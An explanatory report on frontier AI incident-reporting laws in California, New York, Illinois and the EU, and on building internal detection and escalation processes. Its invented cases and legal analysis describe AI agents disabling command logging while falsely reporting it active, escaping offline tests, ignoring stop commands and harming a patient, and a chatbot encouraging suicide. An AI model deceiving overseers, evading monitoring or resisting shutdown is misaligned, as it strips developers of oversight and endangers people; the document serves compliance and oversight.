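# How frontier AI developers detect, escalate and report safety incidents under legal deadlines

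## The reporting duties and the internal process they require

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed rules requiring these companies to tell a public authority when certain things go wrong with a model. Deadlines range from 24 hours to 15 days, depending on the rule and the kind of harm.

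To meet such a deadline, someone in the company has to notice the event, recognise that the law covers it, and refer it to a person who can decide to file. The rules specify the deadline and who must receive the report in some detail, but leave most of this internal process to the companies.

### Who must report, and to whom

California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, after vetoing a stricter predecessor, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's client alert *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards that total, and the developer need not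 have released the model. Extra duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a frontier developer whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer, large or not, must report any "critical safety incident" to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The law defines four categories of these incidents. Developers and members of the public can file reports through a portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Large frontier developers must also send Cal OES a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models inside the company. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

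New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act changed considerably before Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes that version as closer to California's law on key definitions but with a much shorter deadline. Under the text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. The act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

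Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, as the Springfield Business Journal reported. The act, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same effective date, which is also that of New York's law. The Illinois act's reporting section contains no later date, so incident reporting begins that day, while the duty to publish a safety framework begins a year later. Developers must send reports to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General at the same time.

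Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets the three laws as applying to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which in practice means every major frontier developer in the world.

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents, which are defined mainly by harm that has already occurred. Commitment 9 in the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice sets out how a company can meet that obligation. Companies following it send their reports to the AI Office, a body of the European Commission. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide by the evaluation organisation METR for laboratory staff, puts the threshold for a model deployed in the EU at 10^25 operations, a tenth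 of the American figure, unless the AI Office grants a waiver.

Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must comply with Article 55 either way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the chapter. Meta declined, so it must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Kodama and Chen cite Commission guidelines saying that companies in Meta's position should expect more requests for information. The Commission has expected signatories to follow the Code since August 2025, and enforcement is due to begin in August 2026.

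| Instrument | Who must report | Recipient | Maximum fine | Reporting duty in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Cal OES | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Not yet; starts 1 January 2027 |
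| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Not yet; starts 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with Commitment 9 of the Code | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force since August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |

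All the incidents of 2026 therefore fall under California's law and the European rules alone, as far as these four instruments go.

The American fines are small for companies of this size. For a company with revenue just over $500 million, the bottom of California's "large" category, the maximum fine for one violation is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The European maximum, set by Article 101 of the AI Act, is at least 3 percent. All three state laws also require every frontier developer to report, but their fines for failing to report apply only to large ones. A company that has paid for an enormous training run but still has little revenue must report to Cal OES, but faces no fine under SB 53 if it doesn't.

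Outsiders will also find it hard to see who has reported. The three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws and plan to publish anonymised, aggregated information once a year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

### Could the duties change or disappear?

California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, which determine the companies the law covers. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invites public comments on these definitions. The mandatory review does not include the definition of a critical safety incident, which determines the events developers must report.

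Congress is the larger uncertainty, since a federal statute could displace all three state laws. In June 2025 Senator Ted Cruz tried to put a moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, but the Senate rejected it 99–1, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pre-empt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

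However, Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft's provisions on frontier models closely track the three state laws, and calls its passage uncertain. It was still a draft in July 2026. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety proposed so far, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it would preempt so much state law.

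The state laws also allow federal reporting rules to replace their own. Cal OES may designate a federal rule at least as strict as California's, and a developer may then comply with that rule instead. New York's version also requires the developer to send the state a copy of each report at the same time as it reports to federal authorities. Illinois will accept a federal substitute only if it also requires independent audits. A company that builds a reporting process for California will probably still need it if federal rules take over, but would send its reports to a federal agency.

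### From reporting an incident to organising for one

In California, a developer must report an incident once it discovers it. In New York and Illinois, the duty begins once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. On their own, these rules could let a developer avoid reporting by not looking for incidents.

SB 53 separately requires a large frontier developer to write, implement, comply with and publish a "frontier AI framework", which sets out how it manages catastrophic risk. The ten topics the framework must cover include "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents", internal governance to ensure the company carries out its own processes, and the risk from internal use. That last topic includes the risk that a model gets around oversight. If the company breaks its own framework, the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per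 violation, the same maximum as for failing to report an incident.

California can penalise a company for a defective incident process even when no reportable incident has occurred. This may be the most powerful part of the scheme, but the company writes the commitments it is held to. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly noted in September 2025 that the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. If a developer promises that a named officer will review every severe alert within an hour, the Attorney General can enforce that, but she can enforce almost nothing in a promise of "an appropriate response". Cautious lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer vague commitments.

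New York is somewhat stricter than California. It requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, while California requires only a description of how the developer approaches it. New York's new office may also write further rules, including rules on information after an incident. From 2028, Illinois will require each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year to assess its internal controls, including whether it has appointed senior people to run them and given them enough power. The audit covers the act's framework section but not its reporting section, so the auditor will review incident handling through the commitments the developer makes in its framework. New York and Illinois also require each large frontier developer to file the names of three contacts who answer official inquiries.

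The only internal channel that SB 53 prescribes in any detail is for whistleblowers. Large frontier developers must let "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, report serious dangers anonymously. The company must update the employee every month and share the disclosures with its officers and directors at least every quarter. This channel is useful when the normal route has failed, but it cannot replace that route, because a quarterly briefing can easily arrive after a 15-day deadline has passed. An engineer on a consumer product who sees something odd in the logs may well not be a covered employee, although California's general whistleblower law still protects reports of legal violations.

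The European Code is more explicit about detecting incidents. Under Commitment 9, signatories must monitor outside sources such as media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and downstream developers a clear way to report problems.

### Six stages and three teams

The state laws do not set out the steps between an event and a filed report, but any company that intends to file on time has to take roughly the same ones. The process might start when an AI agent, a model that can act through software tools, connects to an outside server during a test that should have kept it offline.

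A person or a tool, such as a network monitor, has to detect the connection. An on-call engineer then triages the alert, deciding whether it is real, how severe it is, and who should handle it. If it looks serious, the engineer escalates it to people with the authority to stop the test or warn the server's owner. Those people, usually with lawyers, decide whether the facts meet a legal definition and which authorities the company must notify. The company files its report, then corrects the fault that let the agent out. All three state laws allow an amended report if the investigation turns up something new.

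A delay at any stage can use up the time available, but the handovers look like the weak point because the relevant knowledge is split between teams. Product teams run the services customers use and see complaints and signs of misuse. Security teams protect the company's systems and its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so they see intrusions and strange network traffic. Frontier-risk teams assess whether a model could cause catastrophic harm and know what it has done in tests.

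In the example, the alert would go to the security team. A security engineer might reasonably log it as a badly configured test environment and close the gap. Only someone who knows the model's record in testing could tell that it had been looking for a way out. If customers are already using the same model, the product team will have to restrict it. The company could miss the incident even if each team did its own job well. The official report must also state whether the incident involved internal use, which someone who works only on the public product may not know.

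### What developers had published before 2026

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds that the ambitious bills failed and that modest ones, which mirrored existing industry practice, became law. That seems right for safety frameworks in general, since the large developers had been publishing them voluntarily, but there was hardly any public practice of incident reporting to mirror.

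The best evidence comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology. In November 2025 it compiled an indicator for its index of AI developers' safety practices. The entry under "serious incident reporting frameworks" was "No information found" for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. By then SB 53 was law but not yet in force, and the EU Code had applied to its signatories for about three months.

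The researchers did find some related commitments. Anthropic had promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than its second safety level, and Google DeepMind said it aimed to share information with authorities if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. Both commitments depend on a model's capabilities, so an accident caused by a less capable model would trigger neither. Anthropic and OpenAI also published regular reports on malicious users they had caught, and four of the five companies, all but xAI, had agreed through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information on threats and vulnerabilities with one another. The institute could not establish how the companies used that agreement.

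A company marked "No information found" may still have had a process. OpenAI told the institute in a survey that it had formal incident response plans, including protocols specific to AI safety, with escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotations across functions. As an example, it cited its withdrawal of a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering. The withdrawal shows that the company could reverse a release quickly once it had decided to, but it is weaker evidence of how fast a worrying test result would reach the people who decide.

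Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave the most specific answer. It reported a documented emergency plan with a trigger threshold, a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster. It also reported at least one full live drill in the past year and a 24-hour protocol for contacting government agencies. Chinese rules from 2023 already required providers to report unlawful content to the authorities, but the institute notes that those rules do not directly address catastrophic risks. Both companies' accounts are self-reported, and the index does not show that anyone checked either one.

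## Turning the legal definitions into an internal test

A developer can report an incident on time only if its staff know which events the law covers. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026), so one test works for all three states. The EU's definition is structured differently and needs its own test. Both definitions contain words that nobody can apply to a new alert, so a company also needs a broader internal category that its engineers can use.

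### The four categories in the state laws

Under the text the California Legislature passed, a critical safety incident is any of the following:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or modification or exfiltration (copying out) of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
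4. a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, under some further conditions.

For weight theft and loss of control, a slight injury to one person is enough, because the definition uses "bodily injury" without the word "serious". But stealing the weights of a very dangerous model and posting them online is not a critical safety incident until someone is injured as a result.

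*SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the changes legislators made to narrow the bill and address opponents' concerns. One was to limit certain categories of incident "to those that actually result in harm". That history would count against a company lawyer who argued that injury was optional.

The catastrophic-harm category takes its scale from the definition of catastrophic risk. That definition also limits how the harm can come about, because the model must do one of these things:

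- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful federal government activity, and from the model's use with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Property can be intangible, but under the New York State Senate's text, a fall in share value does not count as a loss of property. The committee analysis lists the same exclusion for California.

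Arnold and Llerena assume that the actual harm must reach 50 casualties or $1 billion, and the wording supports them, since the risk that must materialise is a risk of harm on that scale. Someone could still argue that if an AI-assisted release of a pathogen killed twelve people, a catastrophic risk had materialised but caused less harm than it might have. A company in that position would be unwise to rely on the narrower reading as a reason not to report.

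None of the three laws defines "loss of control". An agent that keeps working after its operators order it to stop probably qualifies. A chatbot that gives a customer dangerous advice probably doesn't, because the developer can still withdraw or correct the chatbot. Many events fall between these, such as an agent that obeys a stop command but has already done something its instructions forbade. A company should write down its own definition before it has an incident to classify, because afterwards it will have a reason to prefer a narrow one.

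A developer should also base its test on the statute itself rather than on summaries of it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists only three categories of incident and leaves out deception, the only one that requires no harm. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) includes deception but omits the exclusion for evaluations and the requirement of increased risk. Staff using a checklist based on the first summary would never look for deception, while staff relying on the second might report every safety test that succeeds in eliciting it. The Cal OES reporting page does not settle such questions and refers developers to the bill.

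### What the deception category requires

The deception category contains six conditions, and an event must meet all of them:

1. A frontier model is the one acting. A human intruder who tricks the company does not count here.
2. The model uses "deceptive techniques".
3. It uses them against its own developer, rather than a user or another company.
4. It does so to subvert the developer's "controls or monitoring".
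5. This happens outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".
6. The manner in which it happens "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The laws don't define deception either. Arnold and Llerena warn that it is especially hard to define if it depends on what an AI agent intended or tried to hide. Suppose an agent finds a gap in a network filter and uses it to finish a task. It has bypassed a control, but if it didn't try to hide this, it may simply have used every means available. If it also wrote in its progress report that it had stayed offline, the case for deception is much stronger.

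A company could borrow its definition of deception from the EU's Code of Practice. The glossary of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines deception as model behaviours that "systematically produce false beliefs in others", including behaviours that involve evading oversight. An investigator can check this against logs and transcripts without settling whether a model has intentions. But the word "systematically" could exclude a case in which a model misleads its developer only once, about something important. No state has adopted this definition, so a company that uses it is making a reasonable guess about how an American court would interpret "deception".

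The evaluation exclusion exists because developers build tests to tempt a model into switching off its monitoring or lying about its actions. Such behavior means the test has worked, and having to report every positive result would discourage companies from running these tests. But the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", which most naturally means the deception itself. On that reading, it doesn't cover a test of hacking skill. Arnold and Llerena take that view of OpenAI's July 2026 test, during which its models broke into Hugging Face, and consider this one condition arguably met.

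Training seems to fall outside the exclusion. A model that deceives its developer during reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and error from rewards, is not in an evaluation, although developers often take measurements during such training. The simplest precaution is to record, before each test begins, the behaviour it is meant to provoke. Without a dated record, a company could decide after an embarrassing result that it had been testing for deception all along.

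Arnold and Llerena consider increased catastrophic risk the hardest condition to satisfy. They accept that the ability to hack without supervision makes a model potentially more dangerous, but so do most improvements in capability. An incident with limited financial losses and no injuries falls far short of the mass harm in the statute.

The laws also don't specify a baseline for the increase in risk. A company could compare the model's risk with that of earlier models, or with its latest estimate for this one. The estimate looks more workable, because large frontier developers must already publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new model. Suppose a company concludes in its assessment that a model could not cause mass harm because automated monitoring would catch it, and the model then hides its actions from that monitoring for a week. The assessment's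 main argument has failed, so the company could hardly claim that the risk was no higher than it had estimated. If the assessment had not relied on monitoring, the same conduct might barely change the estimate.

A drawback of this baseline is that a company would have less to report if it already assumed the worst about its model. Still, the frontier-risk team can apply it by asking whether the incident contradicts something the company had relied on.

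### The European definition

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that are intended to protect fundamental rights;
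- serious harm to property or the environment.

One death is therefore enough, even if no one has lost control of the model or stolen its weights. The Code also counts serious mental harm, whereas the state laws, except in their catastrophic-harm and deception categories, require bodily injury. The states have a lower threshold for injuries caused by loss of control. A minor injury of this kind is reportable in California but would not count as serious harm to health in Europe.

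The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, from September 2025, gives some help with these terms. It covers high-risk AI systems and expressly leaves aside the reporting duty for general-purpose models, so a frontier developer can use it only by analogy. It suggests that serious harm to health includes a life-threatening illness, a temporary or permanent impairment of a bodily function, or a condition that requires hospital treatment. A disruption may be irreversible if it destroys records that nobody can reliably reconstruct, or disables a power substation that would take years to replace. The guidance limits the fundamental-rights item to significant interference on a large scale.

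The phrase "directly or indirectly" greatly affects how many events qualify. Under the draft guidance, an incident causes a harm if the harm would not have occurred in the same form without the incident, even if another person's decision comes in between. In one of its examples, an AI system indirectly harms a patient by misreading a medical image, which leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. The guidance would limit causation to uses the provider intended and misuse it could reasonably foresee.

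The state laws use plainer verbs, "results in" and "causing", and do not mention indirect causes. A court might well accept a short chain of events anyway, but a company could more easily argue that a doctor, a customer or a criminal had caused the injury.

#### The Code's addition of cybersecurity breaches

The Code lists one kind of event that Article 3(49) does not name, a "serious cybersecurity breach", which includes cyberattacks and the exfiltration or self-exfiltration of model weights. Its glossary defines exfiltration as access to or transfer of the weights from secure storage by an unauthorised actor, by the model itself, or by both, so access alone is enough. Theft of the weights is therefore reportable in Europe from the start, while California's definition leaves it out until someone is injured.

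The glossary also gives the AI Act's definitions precedence, and the Act defines "serious incident" by four kinds of harm. This may leave a gap in the duty to report serious breaches. A company that has signed the chapter has committed itself to reporting them and would struggle to explain why it had not. A company that has not signed, such as Meta, could argue that stolen weights alone cause none of the listed harms and that Article 55 therefore requires no report. The European Commission might answer that the Code shows what a reasonable provider does. Neither text clearly resolves the point.

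Deception, by contrast, is not a serious incident under the Act or the Code unless it leads to a listed harm or a serious breach. The European rules cover far more actual harm than the American ones, but if a model hides from its developer's monitoring and no such harm or breach follows, the incident could be reportable in California but not in the EU.

#### How much suspicion is enough

A signatory to the Code must report once it establishes, or suspects "with reasonable likelihood", that its model led to the harm. If the company knows that a person has died and has reasonable grounds to suspect that its model contributed, it cannot wait for proof of the causal link before reporting.

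Under the "reasonable belief" standard in New York and Illinois, a company would not have to report deception until it reasonably believed that all six conditions were met, including increased catastrophic risk. California's law does not specify how certain a developer must be before it counts as having discovered an incident.

None of these rules gives a probability. The European Commission's draft guidance uses both "reasonably likely" and "more probable" in one sentence explaining causation, and does not specify which applies. A company therefore has to set its own working standard. A low standard is safer, because the state laws and the Code all allow the company to add to a report later.

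### Why responders cannot apply these words to an alert

When an agent connects to an outside server during a test that should have kept it offline, the engineer on call can see the time, the process that opened the connection, the address it reached and the amount of data it sent, but not whether the event meets any of the legal conditions.

The engineer may not know whether a model or a human attacker opened the connection. The alert doesn't show whether the model has passed the computing threshold that makes it a frontier model. If the data went to another company, any harm would occur on machines the engineer can't see, and that company may not have noticed yet.

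Deception requires different evidence. Someone must read what the agent wrote about its actions, compare it with the logs, and find out what its instructions allowed. This could take a few hours for one agent and much longer for hundreds working together. The frontier-risk team then has to compare the incident with the company's assessment to decide whether it shows increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena object to the definition because, in many cases, nobody can know whether an incident shows deception or increased risk without the information that a report is supposed to produce.

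An event may not meet the legal definition until some time after it happens. If an intruder copies a model's weights in March and uses them in September to help carry out an attack that injures someone, the theft becomes a critical safety incident in September. By then the security team may have closed its investigation and deleted the logs. Under a rule that required engineers to escalate only critical safety incidents, they would not have had to escalate the theft in March, when there was still time to preserve the evidence.

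Engineers given the statute as their instructions would probably escalate very little, because on any given night they could honestly say they had seen no injury, no proof of intent and no catastrophic risk.

### A wider internal category

The usual remedy is to separate internal incidents from legally reportable ones. Staff log and escalate any event that meets a broad internal definition, and legal staff then work out which of those events the law requires the company to report.

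Other fields already separate incidents in this way. The EU's main cybersecurity directive, NIS2, defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. Organisations it covers must notify the authorities only of significant incidents, including those that could severely disrupt a service. The OECD calls an event that causes harm an AI incident and a potentially harmful one an AI hazard. An internal category for frontier models needs to include hazards.

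Its triggers should be things that a person or a monitoring tool can observe within minutes. A company might use a list like this:

- an account or process without approval reads a model's weight files;
- a model in an offline environment reaches an outside address;
- logging, monitoring or permissions change without an approved request on a machine where a model is active;
- a model's account of its own actions contradicts the logs;
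- an agent continues to act after a stop command;
- a user, relative, journalist or official links a model to a death, a hospital admission or the failure of an essential service;
- another organisation complains of an attack from the developer's systems.

None of these triggers mentions intent or catastrophic risk, and only the reports from outsiders involve harm. They apply to any capable model, including models below the American computing threshold, because the European threshold is lower and California encourages voluntary reports of incidents with smaller models. A neutral category name such as "safety event" would also help a little, because labeling every alert a "critical safety incident" creates a record that looks like an admission that each one met the legal definition.

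Legal staff can then check each event against the definitions and mark every condition as met, not met or unknown. Each unknown condition needs someone to investigate it and a date for the next review. Otherwise "we don't know whether anyone was hurt" can easily become "nobody was hurt" as the file passes between teams. A report to any of the three states must explain why the incident qualifies, and the company can draw that explanation from the finished worksheet. If the company decides not to report, the worksheet shows how it reached that decision.

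The European rules come close to requiring such a log, because Article 55 obliges providers to keep track of serious incidents as well as report them. A recital to the Code explains that companies cannot do this only in retrospect, because the information may be scattered, lost or overwritten by the time they learn of a serious incident. Reports under the Code must also include any related patterns the company found while monitoring a released model, such as data on near misses, which the glossary defines as situations where a serious incident could have happened but did not. A company that records only serious incidents would have no near misses to report.

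Less is publicly known about what individual developers do. The thresholds that OpenAI and Z.ai described to the Future of Life Institute imply some kind of internal category. A large frontier developer can meet California's framework requirement without publishing its internal triggers. The Code is the clearest published framework that extends record-keeping beyond reportable events.

A wide category produces many false alarms, and engineers who see nothing come of their alerts may stop raising them. It also creates a legal risk, because in New York and Illinois the duty to report depends on what facts the developer has learned, and a detailed log is good evidence of that. Narrowing the log to reduce this risk, as a cautious lawyer might want, would be a mistake, because the events would still happen and the company would have less chance of stopping them. It would also weaken the company's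 position under California's separate requirement to publish and follow a process for identifying incidents.

### Five invented cases

In each of the following invented cases, the model is above both the American and the European computing thresholds, and the developer has signed the Code's safety chapter.

- **Case A.** An outsider copies a model's weights from company storage. Nobody is hurt, and there is no sign that anyone has used the copy.
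- **Case B.** A man in France dies by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot. His family sends the developer transcripts in which the chatbot appears to encourage him.
- **Case C.** A coding agent doing routine work inside the company switches off the tool that records its commands, and states in its report that the tool is running. An engineer notices two days later.
- **Case D.** An agent does the same thing in a test that researchers built to find out whether it would.
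- **Case E.** An agent that manages ambulance bookings for a hospital in Spain ignores repeated stop commands and continues to change records. A crew goes to the wrong address, and the patient suffers lasting damage from the delay.

| Condition | A: copied weights | B: chatbot and death | C: agent hides from monitoring | D: same conduct in a designed test | E: hospital agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
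| Unauthorised access to, change to or copying of weights | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Death or injury results from it | No | Does not arise | Does not arise | Does not arise | Does not arise |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No | No | No | No | No |
| Loss of control | Arguable | Unlikely | Arguable | Unlikely | Yes |
| Death or injury caused by it | No | Does not arise | No | No | Probably |
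| Model deceives developer to subvert controls or monitoring | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Outside a test designed to elicit this | Does not arise | Does not arise | Yes | No | Does not arise |
| Materially increased catastrophic risk | Does not arise | Does not arise | Depends on the model | Does not arise | Does not arise |
| **Reportable in California, New York and Illinois?** | No | Probably not | Depends on the risk | No | Probably |
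| Harm listed in Article 3(49) | Probably none | Death | None | None | Serious harm to health |
| Direct or indirect link to the AI system | Does not arise | Reasonable suspicion is enough | Does not arise | Does not arise | Yes, indirect |
| Serious cybersecurity breach under the Code | Yes | No | Probably not | No | Probably not |
| **Reportable in the EU?** | Yes, under the Code | Yes, if suspicion is reasonable | Probably not | No | Yes |

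In case A, the theft is not reportable in any of the three states because it has caused no injury. The loss-of-control category also requires an injury, so it would not apply even if a copy in a stranger's hands counts as loss of control. In Europe the theft is reportable under the Code. It is harder to call it serious harm to property under the Act. Under the draft guidance, if it applied, the damage would have to stop the owner from using the property as intended, and a company whose weights have been copied still has working weights. The legal team should regularly review the injury condition in case someone later uses the copy to hurt people.

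Case B shows the widest difference between the regimes. A single death falls far short of the catastrophic-harm category, and the chatbot deceived no one at the company. The developer could have changed or withdrawn the model at any time, which weakens any argument from the family's lawyers that a model which ignores its safety training is out of control. The EU definition covers deaths, so the remaining question is whether the chatbot contributed to this one. Millions of people talk to chatbots about their troubles, so the developer could hardly call this use unforeseeable. It would have to examine the transcripts, but would not need to show that the conversations were the only or main cause.

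Case C clearly meets five of the six deception conditions. The sixth is whether the incident demonstrates increased catastrophic risk. There is a good argument that it does if the agent uses a model that can write working cyberattacks and the company's risk assessment relied on recorded commands to catch misuse. There would be little basis for that argument if the model were much weaker or a second monitoring system had recorded everything. Lawyers could reasonably disagree, and their answer would depend largely on what the frontier-risk team told them. The EU rules probably don't require a report because no listed harm has followed, although a signatory should log the event as a possible near miss. The EU answer would change if the agent had used the two days to break into a system it had no permission to enter, since that could be a serious cybersecurity breach.

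The agent in case D behaved the same way, so the classification depends on the written test plan. But the exclusion might not cover everything that happened during the test. If the agent had also disabled monitoring on company machines outside the test environment, the developer would need to ask whether that action took place in the context of the evaluation. A developer that automatically treated everything in a test as unreportable would miss this possible incident.

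In case E, a company would probably have to report to the states as well as the AI Office. The agent ignored its operators and a patient was hurt, but the crew's journey came between the two, so the developer might argue that the agent did not "cause" the injury. That argument is unlikely to succeed in Europe, where an indirect link is sufficient. The laws would differ most clearly on the first day, when the developer knows about the ignored commands and the injured patient but has not yet connected them. In Europe, it would have to start preparing a report as soon as it reasonably suspected a link. New York and Illinois would require a report once the facts supported a reasonable belief, while in California the developer could still claim that it had not discovered a critical safety incident.

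## When the reporting clock starts and what must be filed

All four regimes start the reporting clock when the company learns something about the event, not when the event happens. They differ on what the company has to learn and how sure it has to be.

| Rule | Time allowed | Starting event | First recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | "discovering the critical safety incident" | Cal OES |
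| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours | "a determination" that an incident has occurred, or facts supporting "a reasonable belief" that one has | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Facts supporting "a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| All three states, in an emergency | 24 hours | Discovering that the incident poses "an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury" | A suitable authority, such as the police |
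| Code: serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Becoming aware of the model's "involvement" in the incident | AI Office |
| Code: serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same | AI Office |
| Code: death | 10 days | Same | AI Office |
| Code: serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | Same | AI Office |

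### The state deadlines

California gives developers the most time to report and the vaguest starting point. The reporting section of its statute, as reproduced by the legal research site CounselStack, does not define "discovering" an incident. A developer may learn of an intrusion on Monday, of an injury on Thursday and of the connection between them a week later. The most natural reading is that the developer discovers a critical safety incident only when it knows everything the definition requires, including any injury. On that reading, the 15 days to report start only after an investigation that has no time limit.

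Under the New York State Senate's text, the 72-hour clock starts when a company determines that an incident has occurred or when it has facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. The better reading is that time runs from whichever comes first. That will nearly always be reasonable belief, because a company can hardly determine that an incident has occurred without facts that support believing it. Taken literally, the "or" would let a company wait for its lawyers to make a formal determination and report within 72 hours of that. But the reasonable-belief wording would then have almost no effect, since a company that had missed the first deadline could always make its determination later. New York's new office could settle the point in its rules.

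Illinois's *Public Act 104-0538* avoids the problem because it has no determination trigger. The 72 hours run from the developer "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief". This looks like an objective test, so the clock would start once the company has sufficient facts, even if nobody there has reached that belief.

The 24-hour rule is nearly identical in the three states. The warning goes to the appropriate authority for the incident, which could be a police force or a public safety agency and may not be the office that takes ordinary reports. Preparing a list of contacts in advance would help a company avoid losing hours to finding the right authority, such as the one that handles attacks on water systems.

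The rule also applies only when a developer discovers that "a critical safety incident" poses the danger, so the event must already meet that definition. Suppose a thief copies a model's weights and announces that he will use them tomorrow to attack a hospital. The theft has injured nobody yet, so there is no critical safety incident and the 24-hour duty does not arise, although a company that kept quiet about the threat would be reckless and might well break some other law.

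It is less clear whether the emergency warning replaces the ordinary report. California and New York make the ordinary deadline "subject to" the emergency rule, which leaves some room to argue that one filing is enough. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* treats the Illinois warning as a separate notice. A company should assume the same everywhere, since nothing in these statutes requires the police to forward the warning to Cal OES.

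From January 2027, California's longer deadline will matter much less. A developer covered by all three laws will have to tell New York and Illinois within 72 hours that it reasonably believes a critical safety incident has occurred. All three states define such an incident the same way, so the developer could not then easily claim in California that it had not yet discovered one. Most companies will probably send the same report to all three states on the same day.

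### The European deadlines

The European Commission's Safety and Security Chapter gives signatories ten days to report a death but only five to report stolen model weights, so the deadlines do not depend solely on the severity of the harm. Presumably, the deadline for theft is shorter because an attack or a stolen model may still be doing damage that authorities could help contain, whereas a company often needs time to establish whether its model contributed to a death.

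A signatory's reporting period starts when it becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident. If a newspaper reports that a man has died after long conversations with an unnamed chatbot, a developer's ten days start only when it learns that the chatbot ran on its model.

The deadline is harder to determine when a developer knows its model was involved before it suspects that the model caused harm. Suppose a man dies and his family sends the company transcripts of his chatbot conversations on 1 June. On 9 June, a psychiatrist hired by the company concludes that the conversations probably contributed to his death. The duty to report requires at least a reasonable suspicion of causation, which the company arguably lacked until 9 June. But the ten days run from awareness of involvement, and the company knew on 1 June that the man had been using its chatbot. On a literal reading, the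 report is due on 11 June, two days after the psychiatrist's conclusion. The company could argue that "involvement" means more than use, and the chapter's glossary doesn't define the word, but it would be safer to count from 1 June.

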